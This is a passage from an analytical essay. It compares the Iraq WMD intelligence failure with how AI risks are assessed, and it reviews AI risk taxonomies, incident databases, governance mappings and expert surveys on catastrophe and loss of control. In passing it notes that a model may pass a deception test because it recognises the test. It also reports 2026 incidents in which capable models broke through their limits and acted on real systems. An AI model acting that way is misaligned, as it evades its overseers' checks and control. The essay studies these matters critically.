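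The CIA's best argument was that Iraq had specified the tubes more precisely than rockets usually require, and the committee agreed that it had. But American rocket engineers told the committee's staff that the tubes were "perfectly usable" for rockets, and that inexperienced engineers tend to ask for too much precision. IAEA inspectors confirmed this explanation in early 2003. An Iraqi engineer told them that his ministry had ordered him to improve the rocket without significantly changing its design, so he could change only the precision of the tubes. The inspectors matched each change the ministry approved to a purchase request. They also found 13,000 finished rockets, and old tubes that had corroded outdoors, which explained why Iraq wanted a protective coating on the new ones. On 7 March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion, the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that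 his inspectors had found no evidence that the tubes were for anything except rockets.

The CIA had sought outside opinions, but in a way that made agreement likely. On 16 September 2002 it gave a team of contractors material it had chosen. The team endorsed the CIA's view the next day without discussing the material with the Energy Department. A defence of the CIA reprinted by National Review describes what seems to be the same team as people from Oak Ridge National Laboratory who had built centrifuges. That experience was relevant, but the head of the laboratory's intelligence office told the Senate committee that the vast majority of the Energy Department's experts disagreed with the CIA. The Institute for Science and International Security (2003), which studies nuclear proliferation, concluded that the process let weak evidence prevail over strong evidence.

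### Expertise as well as interest

Four agencies that analyze every kind of intelligence took a position on the aluminum tubes, and they split evenly. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought the tubes were for centrifuges, while the Energy Department and the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research thought they probably were not. The estimate nevertheless attributed the centrifuge view to "most agencies". That majority depended on counting two agencies that collect intercepts and satellite images but do not do this kind of analysis.

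Only the State Department was unconvinced that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme. The Energy Department thought it was, citing Iraq's attempts to buy magnets, Saddam's meetings with nuclear scientists and a report that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger. The State Department's analysts wrote that Iraq's activities did not "add up to a compelling case" and declined to predict when Iraq might have a nuclear weapon. They had relied on the Energy Department's specialists to assess the tubes, but they held the rest of the evidence to a stricter standard than those specialists did.

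Most of the agencies thought that Iraq was probably developing a small drone to spread biological agents. Air Force intelligence, which had the main responsibility for analysing drones, dissented in a footnote. It thought the drone's size suggested reconnaissance, though the drone could in principle carry such agents. The Senate committee found no report that Iraq intended to use the small drones to spread biological agents, and it judged that the Air Force's footnote described the evidence more accurately.

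In both disputes the specialists were closer to the truth. A reader who discounts every assessment because of its source's interests will also discard any expertise behind it. In 1960 the Air Force exaggerated the number of Soviet missiles while seeking money for its own. In 2002 it corrected an exaggerated account of Iraqi drones, when it had no comparable stake in the answer.

Official responsibility for a subject does not guarantee expertise, though. The National Ground Intelligence Center, the Army body responsible for analysing weapons such as rockets, said the tubes were "highly unlikely" to be rocket casings. Its analyst did not know about the Medusa, an Italian rocket that Iraq was copying and whose tubes had the same alloy and dimensions. He had not read the Energy Department's papers either. Brookings calls the Energy Department the "only consistent bright spot" in the affair, but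 this is too generous because the department was wrong about the wider nuclear programme.

### How the dissents shrank

On 4 October 2002, three days after the agencies approved the secret estimate, the government published a version for the public, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). The main conclusions changed as follows:

| Subject | Secret estimate | Public paper |
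|---|---|---|
| Aluminium tubes | Most agencies think they are for centrifuges; the Energy Department thinks they probably are not | Most specialists think they are for centrifuges; "some believe" they are for conventional weapons |
| Nuclear programme | Most agencies think Iraq is restarting it; the State Department finds the evidence inadequate | "Most analysts" think Iraq is restarting it |
| Chemical stockpile | Probably 100 to 500 tons, despite "little specific information" | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
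| Drones | Probably for biological agents; the Air Force disagrees | "Most analysts" think they are probably for biological agents |

Readers of the public paper could not tell that "some" meant the government's centrifuge specialists. The editors also cut "we judge" from several sentences, which turned opinions into statements of fact. They added that Iraq might use biological weapons against the American homeland. The secret version had described such attacks only as something Saddam might order if he feared for his regime's survival or wanted revenge.

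The official in charge of the public paper said he had removed "we" for reasons of style, because he did not know whose name would be on it. But a 1998 government paper had expressed doubt without "we", using phrases such as "Iraq probably". Other officials said that naming the dissenting agencies might have given Iraq a plausible cover story for the tubes. Iraq had already told the IAEA in 1996 that its tubes were for rockets, so it would have learned little new from the dissent.

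The White House released the State Department's dissent and the other main conclusions in July 2003, four months after the invasion. In June 2004 the CIA responded to a request for the whole document by releasing 93 pages, only 14 of which contained any text, according to the National Security Archive (2004), a research group that campaigns for the release of government records.

### Why the agencies were wrong

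Iraq's record gave analysts reason to be suspicious. After the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that its nuclear programme was more advanced than American intelligence had believed. In the 2002 estimate, analysts recalled this error and warned that they were probably seeing only part of Iraq's weapons programmes.

The experience of 1991 was evidence that Iraq could hide things, so finding nothing was only weak evidence against a hidden programme. But it was not evidence for one, just as the failure to detect the Soviet device in Team B's report was not evidence that the device existed. The Senate committee objected that the warning implied programmes larger than those the estimate described, when the gaps could equally have meant that the programmes were dormant. Once inspectors returned in November 2002, the chance of finding a hidden programme rose, so their failure to find one should have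 been much stronger evidence against it. Rovner finds in his FPRI essay that neither the American nor the British agencies seriously reconsidered. The Butler review, a British official inquiry of 2004, also found a tendency to overreact to past errors, which risked turning worst cases into accepted wisdom.

Overcorrection for the surprise of 1991 does not explain why the agencies changed their minds when they did, in 2001 and 2002. Between 1997 and 2000, when that surprise was more recent, they repeatedly judged that Iraq did not appear to have restarted its nuclear programme.

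The political scientist Robert Jervis, who had earlier studied an intelligence failure for the CIA, thinks the mistake was mostly not due to political pressure. In his 2010 book *Why Intelligence Fails*, he argues that the main inferences were reasonable given Iraq's past behaviour, but that the analysts' methods were poor. They did not seriously test other explanations or ask what they should expect to see if they were wrong. He thinks better analysis would have made the estimate less certain without reversing it. He notes that the intelligence services of countries that opposed the war made much the same mistake.

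Jervis also points out that officials pressed hardest on a different question, Iraq's links with the terrorist group al-Qaeda, and that the CIA largely held out there. The evidence the Senate committee collected supports him. The CIA's head of analysis said the repeated questioning was about terrorism, not weapons. Pentagon staff took their own case for the al-Qaeda link to Tenet in August 2002, and one of them advised colleagues to ignore the CIA's interpretation of its own reports. The CIA still reported only contacts, training and talk of a safe haven, from sources "of varying reliability". It had not resisted entirely, though, because in June it had told its analysts to stretch the evidence as far as it would go.

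Rovner gives politics a larger role. In his thesis, he argues that leaders who have committed themselves to a controversial policy have a strong motive to make intelligence agencies support it in public, because people assume that the agencies have secret evidence. He dates the change in Iraq estimates to the summer of 2002. No earlier estimate had put the chemical stockpile above 100 tons, and the new upper limit of 500 tons came from the size of the stockpile before the Gulf War, not from new information. To interest the press, an official working on the British government's public dossier suggested issuing it in the name of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which prepares Britain's intelligence assessments.

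The dates help to separate these explanations. In April 2001, the CIA decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. This was before the attacks of 11 September and more than a year before the pressure Rovner describes, so his account cannot explain that error. It is a much better explanation of the public paper, which officials began in May 2002 at the request of a White House committee, months before the senators asked for an estimate. Poor method therefore explains most of the misreading of the tubes, and politics explains much of the certainty with which the government presented it.

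The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) lists five signs of unusual pressure: the Vice President's visits to the CIA, officials' demands for raw intelligence, the speed of the estimate, its many dissents, and the Pentagon's separate intelligence unit. The speed and the dissents are weak evidence, because senators had set the deadline and agencies that had been successfully intimidated would have dissented less. An email from February 2003 is better evidence of the atmosphere. Secretary of State Colin Powell was about to tell the UN that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, relying mainly on an Iraqi defector whom American intelligence called Curveball. The only American official who had met Curveball before the war warned that he might be unreliable. A CIA manager replied that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said". The manager later told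 the Senate committee that he had got this impression from the newspapers.

The committee interviewed more than 200 people and found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change their judgements on Iraq's weapons. Its staff mostly asked analysts whether they had been pressured. That question can reveal bullying but is less likely to reveal subtle signals. One Pentagon analyst said that people generally understood which assessments officials would welcome, but he could not name one that had changed as a result. In a statement attached to the report, three Democratic members argued that the agencies had worked under intense pressure.

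The American and British governments also set up the inquiries themselves. President Bush appointed the commission led by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb. According to the Arms Control Association, it found the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements. But SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States* records that the commissioners had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence. The British government set up the Butler review, which found no deliberate distortion but criticised the omission of caveats from the dossier. Jervis independently reached a similar view of the analysts, so these findings may well be right. They are much weaker evidence about the leaders, whose use of the intelligence the commission could not examine.

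Kaufmann argues that public debate, the "marketplace of ideas", failed to correct the government's claims because the government controlled the secret evidence and had more authority on foreign policy than its critics, while the press and the opposition did too little to challenge it. The shock of 11 September made this failure more likely. The dispute over the tubes fits his account well. *The New York Times* reported it in September 2002, but quoted an unnamed official who said that the best experts at laboratories such as Oak Ridge supported the CIA, when most of them did not.

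### Lessons for AI policy

*Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular with people who worry about AI risk, draws its main lesson from the September 11 attacks. Before the attacks, only one of several factions around Bush wanted to overthrow Saddam. The attacks gave this faction control of policy, although Iraq had no part in them. The essayist, who claims no expertise, suggests that an AI disaster short of human extinction could likewise empower people with an extreme plan, including those who fear an AI takeover, and that they might carry it out badly. The essay also makes a brief point more relevant to threat assessment, that people outside the administration deferred to it too much because much of its evidence was secret.

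The comparison holds for evidence that only an AI company or a government can see. The most useful information that secrecy about the tubes kept from the public was who disagreed, what they specialised in and why they disagreed. Intelligence agencies had a formal way to record dissent, which let the Senate committee reconstruct the argument afterwards, but AI companies seldom attach their staff's objections to published assessments of their models. Deferring to whoever had the most access would also have misled readers in 2002, since the CIA had plenty of secret reports but the Energy Department understood centrifuges better.

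The comparison is weaker for AI models that outsiders can use. Shanghai AI Lab and CAISI could both test the same DeepSeek model, whereas journalists could not inspect an Iraqi rocket factory. Forecasts of future AI systems also differ from the Iraq claims, which searchers could check within two years because they concerned what Iraq possessed in 2002. The interests involved may differ too. The Bush administration's claims supported a war it wanted, while a company that exaggerates the danger of its own product may bring regulation on itself. A closer parallel would be a government's claims about a rival country's AI, when officials control the evidence and already favour a policy that the claims would justify.

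An AI model that behaves well in a test for deception may be safe, or it may have recognised that it was being tested, much as an empty Iraqi factory might have meant either disarmament or concealment. A good result is therefore more reassuring when the test is harder to recognise.

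## Published lists of AI risks compared

In 2002 the American intelligence agencies argued about a danger they had all agreed to examine, but people who assess AI also disagree about which dangers to examine. Companies, governments and researchers have published dozens of risk taxonomies, lists that sort the dangers of AI into categories. Comparing these lists shows which dangers each institution thought worth naming and which it left out. Taxonomies usually give no probabilities, so nobody can check them against events as historians checked the forecasts of Soviet missiles.

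### A common grid

Taxonomies are hard to compare because their makers use different words for the same danger and the same word for different dangers. "Privacy" may mean that a model leaks personal details from its training data, or that a government uses AI to watch its citizens. A team at MIT and the University of Queensland built the AI Risk Repository, a public database that sorts published lists into one set of categories. The first version, in August 2024, held about 770 risks from 43 documents (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *Repository Update*, 2025). The current version holds 1,725 risks from 74 documents (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, *The AI Risk Repository*, 2026).

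The team collected 17,288 papers and reports and used a machine-learning tool to decide which to read first. Forty-three qualified, and experts and the public later recommended the other 31. The researchers copied out each risk as its authors had presented it. To sort the risks, they started from a taxonomy that researchers at DeepMind, led by Laura Weidinger, had published in 2022. They placed risks in it, changed the categories where a risk did not fit, and repeated this until every relevant risk had a place. After three rounds they had seven domains and 23 subdomains. They later added a 24th subdomain for dangers that arise when several AI systems interact.

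The risks that most often did not fit the DeepMind taxonomy concerned AI systems that malfunction or misbehave, attacks on AI systems, and failures of governance, including races between developers. The taxonomy dealt only with language models, and that narrow scope explains the gaps at least as well as DeepMind's interests do. The lack of a category for races between AI companies might reflect DeepMind's position as a leading AI company, but the taxonomy also had no category for AI systems that malfunction.

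In an early draft of the grid, lethal autonomous weapons had their own subcategory. In the final version they share one subdomain with malicious software and biological weapons, while discrimination and toxic content take up three. A detailed list of ten kinds of weapon would therefore cover one of the 24 subdomains, and a short list about bias could cover three.

In the 2024 version, the average document covered 34% of the subdomains. Unfair discrimination appeared in 63% of the documents, and competitive dynamics, the category that covers AI races, appeared in only 12%. The current figures are mostly similar. The median document covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, and no document covers more than 20. Discrimination still appears in 63%, but competitive dynamics has risen to 21%, so about ten of the 31 newer documents must mention it. Worry about an AI race may have grown, and the people recommending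 documents may also have had different interests from the authors found in the original search.

Slattery and colleagues left out non-English documents and documents about a single kind of risk, so a specialist report on AI and biological weapons, however alarming, would not count towards these percentages.

### Who lists what

Slattery and colleagues published their classification of every document, so readers can compare lists by the institutions that produced them. Many of the lists come from AI safety researchers, who worry mostly about catastrophe and loss of control, or from AI ethics researchers, who worry mostly about discrimination and other harms that AI systems already cause. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, published in 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, covers six subdomains. A taxonomy of "sociotechnical harms" published the same year by a team led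 by Renee Shelby, a Google researcher, covers ten.

The only risks on both lists are large-scale disinformation, large-scale surveillance and the concentration of power. The nonprofit's list also includes weapons, competitive dynamics, governance failure and AI systems that pursue their own goals, while Google's adds discrimination, privacy, false information, fraud, overreliance on AI and environmental harm. Both teams said in their titles what kind of harm they were looking for, so the lists may differ more because of self-selection and scope than because of pressure from an employer. The difference also runs against the suspicion that companies talk about distant catastrophes to distract people from present harms, since Google's researchers listed the present harms.

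DeepMind researchers published two lists in 2023 that differ even more. *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* covers two subdomains, and *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* covers fifteen. Both came from the same employer, so a list's purpose can matter more than the institution that produced it.

A larger group of company lists includes seven of the 20 most cited taxonomies in the repository, which have a first author at DeepMind, Google, the Chinese company ByteDance or Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The eighth list is IBM's. None of the eight includes competitive dynamics. That is weak evidence of bias, because if 21% of all lists include it, eight lists picked at random would all omit it about one time in seven. Five of the eight include the concentration of power, compared with 41% of all documents, but three of those five come from Weidinger's team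 and largely repeat one another.

It is easier to name a risk in a research paper than to promise to act on it. An AI company's employee, for example, can write about the concentration of power more easily than the company can commit to having less of it. Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, scored 21 governance instruments against 29 risks, from 0 for a risk that an instrument ignores to 3 for one that it backs with enforcement. The average was 0.64, and economic and social risks scored close to zero. Franklin argues that AI companies' frameworks deal well with risks that overlap with their commercial interests, because safe products let a company keep expanding. In Franklin's view, the frameworks skip risks that the companies help create, such as market concentration and job losses. The scores are one person's judgement, but the argument is compatible with the record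 of the eight lists.

Official lists differ too. The generative AI profile that NIST, the American standards agency, published in 2024 covers ten subdomains. A framework that China's national cybersecurity standards committee published the same year covers fifteen, including competitive dynamics and AI systems that pursue their own goals, neither of which is in NIST's profile. NIST had a narrower task because it was writing only about generative AI, but concern about AI systems with their own goals is evidently not limited to American nonprofits.

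*AI Risk Categorization Decoded* (AIR 2024), by Zeng, Klyman and colleagues, compares companies with governments directly. It extracts 314 risk categories from 16 company policies and eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China to show where public and private ideas of risk overlap. Slattery and colleagues found that this taxonomy covers 11 of their subdomains but none of the six in the domain for AI system safety, which includes unreliable systems as well as uncontrolled ones. One likely reason is that laws and company policies mostly restrict what people may do with a system, so a taxonomy drawn from them will contain many forbidden uses and few ways for the system itself to go wrong. A difference between companies and governments cannot explain the omission, because neither group's documents covered those six subdomains.

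| List | Institutional home or source | Subdomains covered, out of 24 | Discrimination | Competitive dynamics | AI pursuing its own goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* | Center for AI Safety | 6 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sociotechnical harms | Google | 10 | Yes | No | No |
| *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* | DeepMind | 2 | No | No | No |
| *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation* | DeepMind | 15 | Yes | No | Yes |
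| IBM's list | IBM | 16 | Yes | No | No |
| Generative AI profile | NIST | 10 | Yes | No | No |
| Chinese standards framework | National cybersecurity committee | 15 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AIR 2024 | Company and government policies | 11 | Yes | Yes | No |

A single reviewer classified each risk, and nobody has yet tested whether outsiders would classify them the same way. A difference of one or two subdomains between lists therefore means little, and a single "no" in the table could be due to wording.

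### Developers, researchers and recorded incidents

Lists can also be compared with what has gone wrong so far. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks listed by developers and by researchers with 869 cases from the AI Incident Database, which volunteers compile from news reports of AI systems causing harm. The developers' risks come from all the model cards on Hugging Face in July 2024. Model cards are short documents that describe what an AI model does and where it fails. The researchers' risks come from an earlier version of the MIT repository. OpenAI's GPT-4o extracted the risks from the cards and assigned them, and the incidents, to the repository's seven domains.

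| Kind of risk | Developers' model cards | Researchers' lists | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity, and AI system safety and failures, combined | 81% | About 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

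Developers concentrated on biased output and technical failure, which accounted for about half of the incidents. Researchers focused much more on privacy, harm to society and the environment, and people's dependence on AI. Together, these made up 37% of the researchers' risks but 14% of incidents. Rao and colleagues do not treat this gap as a mistake, because social harms develop slowly and rarely make the news as separate events.

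They conclude that both groups neglected malicious use and misinformation. This is clearly true of developers but less true of researchers, who gave malicious use 17% of their attention when it caused 22% of the incidents. The gap is wider for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, which made up 15% of the incidents but 5% of the risks in the current version of the repository.

One developer warned that a video model "outputs realistic faces". This was true, but it left readers to work out for themselves that such videos could be used for fraud. Elsewhere, criminals used deepfake videos to cheat Canadian immigrants out of thousands of dollars. Rao and colleagues suggest that developers overlook such harms because they depend on unpredictable human behaviour. Developers also have a commercial reason not to mention crimes their product makes easier, whereas a warning that a model makes mistakes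 may protect them from complaints. We cannot tell from the study which explanation is right, but the commercial one would not apply to the many developers on Hugging Face who are individuals with nothing to sell.

The model cards are also weaker evidence than their number suggests. Of 461,181 cards, 64,116 had a section on risks, but 52,983 of those sections contained only the template's request for details. Only 9,668 cards contained any substance. Developers also copy one another's cards, often because they have adapted somebody else's model, and 96% of the risk sections were exact duplicates. Rao and colleagues kept the duplicates in their comparison, so a paragraph that thousands of people had copied counted thousands of times. The 81% may therefore reflect a few popular models more than the beliefs of developers in general.

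The classification adds some error. GPT-4o agreed with human reviewers on 84% of 50 sampled risks from the cards. When Rao and colleagues ran it on the MIT repository, most of its disagreements with the human classification involved malicious use, misinformation and system failures, which often overlap. Such errors could easily explain the difference between 10% and 13% for misinformation, but not the one between 4% and 22% for malicious use.

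### What American governments write about

Governments' laws, orders and guidance reflect their priorities. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, keeps an archive of such documents called AGORA. The MIT team and CSET used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to identify which of the 24 subdomains each document covered. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) reports more than 1,000 documents by April 2026. Most are American, and most of those are federal.

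According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, the documents most often covered attacks on AI systems, unreliable systems, privacy and lack of transparency. They least often covered the welfare of AI systems, interactions between AI systems, the devaluation of human work, the concentration of power and environmental harm.

The language model also overstated coverage of "governance failure", which CSET had listed first among the most covered risks when it announced the pilot study. The subdomain refers to rules and oversight that fail to keep up with AI, but the model tended to find coverage wherever a document used the language of governance, as nearly every law about AI does. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now says that nobody should rely on this result. The team had chosen the model by comparing five models with six human reviewers on only six documents, and in 2026 it was still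 working on a proper validation study.

In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) used the project's classifications to study 684 federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026. They also put governance among the well-covered risks. Their scoring rules require a document to describe how governance might fail, but the finding needs the same caution because the classifications come from the same project.

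The results by sector bear more directly on institutional interests. Public administration and national security received some of the heaviest coverage. Finance and healthcare received less, although experts in a separate survey rated both as highly vulnerable. The federal government thus wrote a great deal about its own use of AI. A president can order federal departments to change how they use AI, while new duties for banks or hospitals usually take legislation or lengthy rule-making, so this emphasis need not mean that officials see the greatest danger in government.

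AGORA also leaves out most general laws, even when they apply to AI. An antitrust law can restrain a dominant AI company without mentioning AI, and labour law may protect workers whose employers automate their jobs. The low scores for the concentration of power and the devaluation of human work may therefore partly reflect how CSET defined the archive. Many of the documents are also bills that never became law, so the mapping is a better measure of attention to a risk than of protection against it. Even that attention is often slight, since for nearly every subdomain, fewer than half of the federal documents that mentioned it described specific measures, typically in about a paragraph.

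### Deskilling, dependence and industry money

People may lose skills they hand over to AI or become emotionally dependent on it. About a third of the documents in the repository mention overreliance, and about a third mention the loss of human agency, which includes the weakening of people's thinking. But they make up only 7% of the risks researchers list and 0.6% of those in model cards. The grid also splits these risks across categories, which makes them look rarer than they are. Slattery and colleagues treat emotional dependence as overreliance, but they mention addictive products under faulty design, in the subdomain for systems that lack ability or robustness.

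Franklin's argument also applies here. A company that earns money when people use its chatbot has little reason to list heavy use as a danger. It can admit that the chatbot sometimes gives wrong answers, because fixing that would improve the product, whereas reducing dependence might shrink the business. Academic incentives could work in the same direction. A researcher can measure biased answers in an afternoon by questioning a model, but would need to follow workers for years to learn whether they had lost a skill. An academic who needs to publish soon will therefore prefer to study bias, regardless of funding.

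Industry money may narrow the range of subjects further. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They argued that such funding improves a company's public image, gives it influence over universities' events and decisions, shapes the questions scientists ask, and helps it find academics already sympathetic to it. An interviewee described this last effect, selection by funders, to Wei and colleagues.

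The comparison with tobacco shows that companies can influence research, but not how much of the literature on AI risk they have changed. It is also imperfect because tobacco companies disputed strong evidence that their product killed people, while much of the evidence on AI is still uncertain.

The most cited taxonomies show a more open kind of influence. DeepMind's first list of language-model risks, from 2021, had 1,106 citations by November 2025, about five times as many as the Center for AI Safety's overview, though DeepMind's list had been out two years longer. Its 2022 successor became the starting point for the MIT repository, which other researchers now use as a common framework. Scholars adopted DeepMind's categories because they were published early and well defined. As a result, a company's description of the field shaped the tool that others use to compare companies with everyone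 else.

Charitable money can have the same effect. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, paid for the repository and is a major funder of research on catastrophic risks from AI. Slattery and colleagues state that the funder had no role in the work. Two members of the team worked for Harmony Intelligence, a company that tests AI systems for danger. The new domain for AI system safety suits the interests of both organizations, but the team added it because many risks in the published lists fit no other domain, which anyone can check in the public data.

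### Why a count does not measure risk

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the number of documents in their database that mention a harm does not measure how likely or how bad it would be. A danger may appear on many lists because it is common, easy to study, or copied from earlier lists by the makers of later ones. Copied entries add no evidence, just as the CIA's nine further papers on Iraq's aluminium tubes added none. Discrimination appears in 63% of documents and AI welfare in 3%, but this does not show that discrimination is 21 times as serious.

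Incident databases avoid some of these problems because they record things that happened. They are a better guide to frequent, visible harms such as fraud, and the gap between the incidents and the model cards is a good reason for developers to take fraud more seriously. But they depend on what journalists choose to report, and a scam with a named victim makes a better story than a gradual loss of skill. Michaels, Saeri and Slattery (2026) also note in *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* that the MIT team files each incident under one domain even when it belongs in several. Incident counts also ignore severity. In Rao and colleagues' data, a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear spray and injured workers counts the same as an image search for "CEO" in which the first woman to appear was a Barbie doll.

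A database of past incidents cannot include a catastrophe that has not yet happened. If an AI disaster has the same probability *p* of happening each year, independently of other years, the chance that a database covering *n* years contains no example of it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, a ten-year database will contain no example about 90% of the time. If the disaster were impossible, the database would never contain one, so the absence of examples barely distinguishes a 1% annual risk from no risk. Ten years without the disaster are strong evidence only against very high annual probabilities. An annual risk of 26% would still produce no examples in ten years about 5% of the time.

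The calculation also assumes that the danger stays the same from year to year. But AI systems are becoming more capable, so we can learn even less about stronger systems from quiet years with weaker ones. None of this is evidence that a catastrophe is likely. An empty record does not support the fear of loss of control, and it gives very little reason to dismiss it.

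## Surveys of experts in different professions

Lists of risks and records of past incidents cannot give the probability of a disaster that has never happened, so researchers ask experts to estimate it. In 2026 two teams published estimates from expert panels, one drawn mostly from the American government's national security agencies and the other mostly from universities and research organisations. The security panel's median estimate was a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. On average, the research panel gave AI systems with dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The two estimates are not directly comparable because they cover different outcomes and time periods.

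### The two panels

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, invited 350 people to take a survey, finding them through its professional networks and participants' suggestions. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026) reports the answers of the 111 who completed it between 30 April and 15 July. Of these, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, and nearly half of that group had served in the Defense Department.

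IST asked the panel to rank the three greatest threats that AI poses to American national security. Misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, was in the top three for 72% of the panel, automated disinformation for 51%, and people gradually ceding decisions to AI for 39%. The median answer for loss of control was 33%, but few panelists gave answers near it. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, with clusters at the high and low ends.

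Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's answers in between. In September 2025 they asked 272 specialists in AI risk, from 37 countries, to rate the risks and explain their ratings. In October and November the specialists could revise their ratings after seeing charts of the group's answers, other people's anonymous reasons and summaries written by a language model. Of the 272, 214 finished all three rounds. Anonymity should stop a famous participant from swaying the rest, and exchanging reasons can clear up misunderstandings. But experts can also move towards the group's view without learning anything, so agreement in the last round is weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who hadn't seen each other's answers.

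The team used the MIT repository's 24 subdomains as its list of risks. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and companies added no new safeguards, and once assuming that they took practical, affordable precautions. In the first scenario, their average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18% for the centralisation of power. In the second, these figures fell to 12%, 12% and 11%.

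Both panels worried most about weapons. When Saeri and colleagues let each expert choose three top concerns, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5%. The difference from the security panel's 72% means little, because the research panel spread its choices over 24 options. IST had also asked about threats to American national security. Misuse by an adversary is almost by definition such a threat, while an American company that grew too powerful would fit the question badly, however dangerous it was.

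### What counts as a catastrophe

The research panel's definition of catastrophe covered any outcome that caused more than a million deaths, caused more than $100 billion in losses (about a thousandth of what the world economy produces in a year), or met one of several other descriptions, such as authoritarian lock-in or a total surveillance state. An outcome could therefore qualify without killing anyone. Suppose an expert sees a 2% chance of a million deaths and a 15% chance of a $100 billion loss, and thinks that any disaster that kills a million people would also cost that much. On these two criteria, the expert's chance of catastrophe is 15%. A reader who remembers only the million deaths would think the expert's estimate of mass death was more than seven times higher than it was.

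The team first set the financial threshold for a catastrophe at $10 billion, but found while testing its questions that this was too low. Estimates already put the yearly damage from some harms, such as cybercrime, above that amount, so experts could have classed present conditions as catastrophic. The team raised the threshold to $100 billion, but "severe" losses stopped at $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss fit no level.

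Forecasting tournaments have used a much stricter definition of catastrophe, the death of 800 million people, and produced much lower estimates. Saeri and colleagues cite tournament estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The research panel's highest figure is about 60 times the top of that range. The tournaments and the panel had different participants, so the stricter definition may not explain the whole gap.

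IST's survey separates the two explanations better because the same panel answered several questions. In the survey, 26% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. A majority put the chance that AI would drive humanity extinct within 50 years below 1%. The estimates were lower for extinction, even though its deadline was decades later, which should have raised them. The respondents' jobs and the survey's funder were the same for both questions, so neither can explain the drop.

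Most of the panel evidently thought that AI could escape human control without killing many people. "Outside human control" could mean a permanent takeover or an AI agent that breaks out of a test for a few hours. In July and August 2026, shortly after the survey closed, AI companies and a government institute disclosed incidents in which highly capable models broke through their limits and acted against real systems. On the loosest reading, the median respondent gave a 33% chance to something that has already happened.

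The two panels also estimated risk over different periods. Among the 24 subdomains, AI pursuing its own goals is the closest match to loss of control, and the research panel gave it about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years without new safeguards. If the risk were the same every year, a five-year chance of *p* would become 1 − (1 − *p*)² over ten years, and 17% would become 31%. That is close to the security panel's 33%, but only by coincidence, because the research panel's figure requires a catastrophe and the security panel's does not.

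Because of the answer format, some of the research panel's high figures may also reflect uncertainty more than alarm. An expert with no idea what to expect, who divided 100 points equally among five levels of harm, would give catastrophe 20%. One sign of this effect is that the panel gave all 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content, at least a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2030, even with precautions.

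Saeri and colleagues report that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without new safeguards, and they warn readers not to combine these chances. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If any catastrophe would count under all 18 risks, the chance would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the panel how much the risks overlap.

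A survey's reported result can be several times higher or lower depending on whether it is a mean or a median. The research panel's figures are means, which a few very high answers can pull up, while IST reported medians. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 AI researchers in a 2023 survey answered a question about the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%.

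| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' security panel | AI operates outside human control | 10 years | Median 33% |
| The same panel | AI-caused catastrophe kills over 10 million people | 2050 | 26% gave at least a 10% chance |
| The same panel | AI-driven human extinction | 50 years | Most gave under 1% |
| Saeri and colleagues' research panel | Catastrophe from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | Mean 21.5% |
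| The same panel | Catastrophe from centralised power | 2030 | Mean 18% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |

### AI researchers and forecasters

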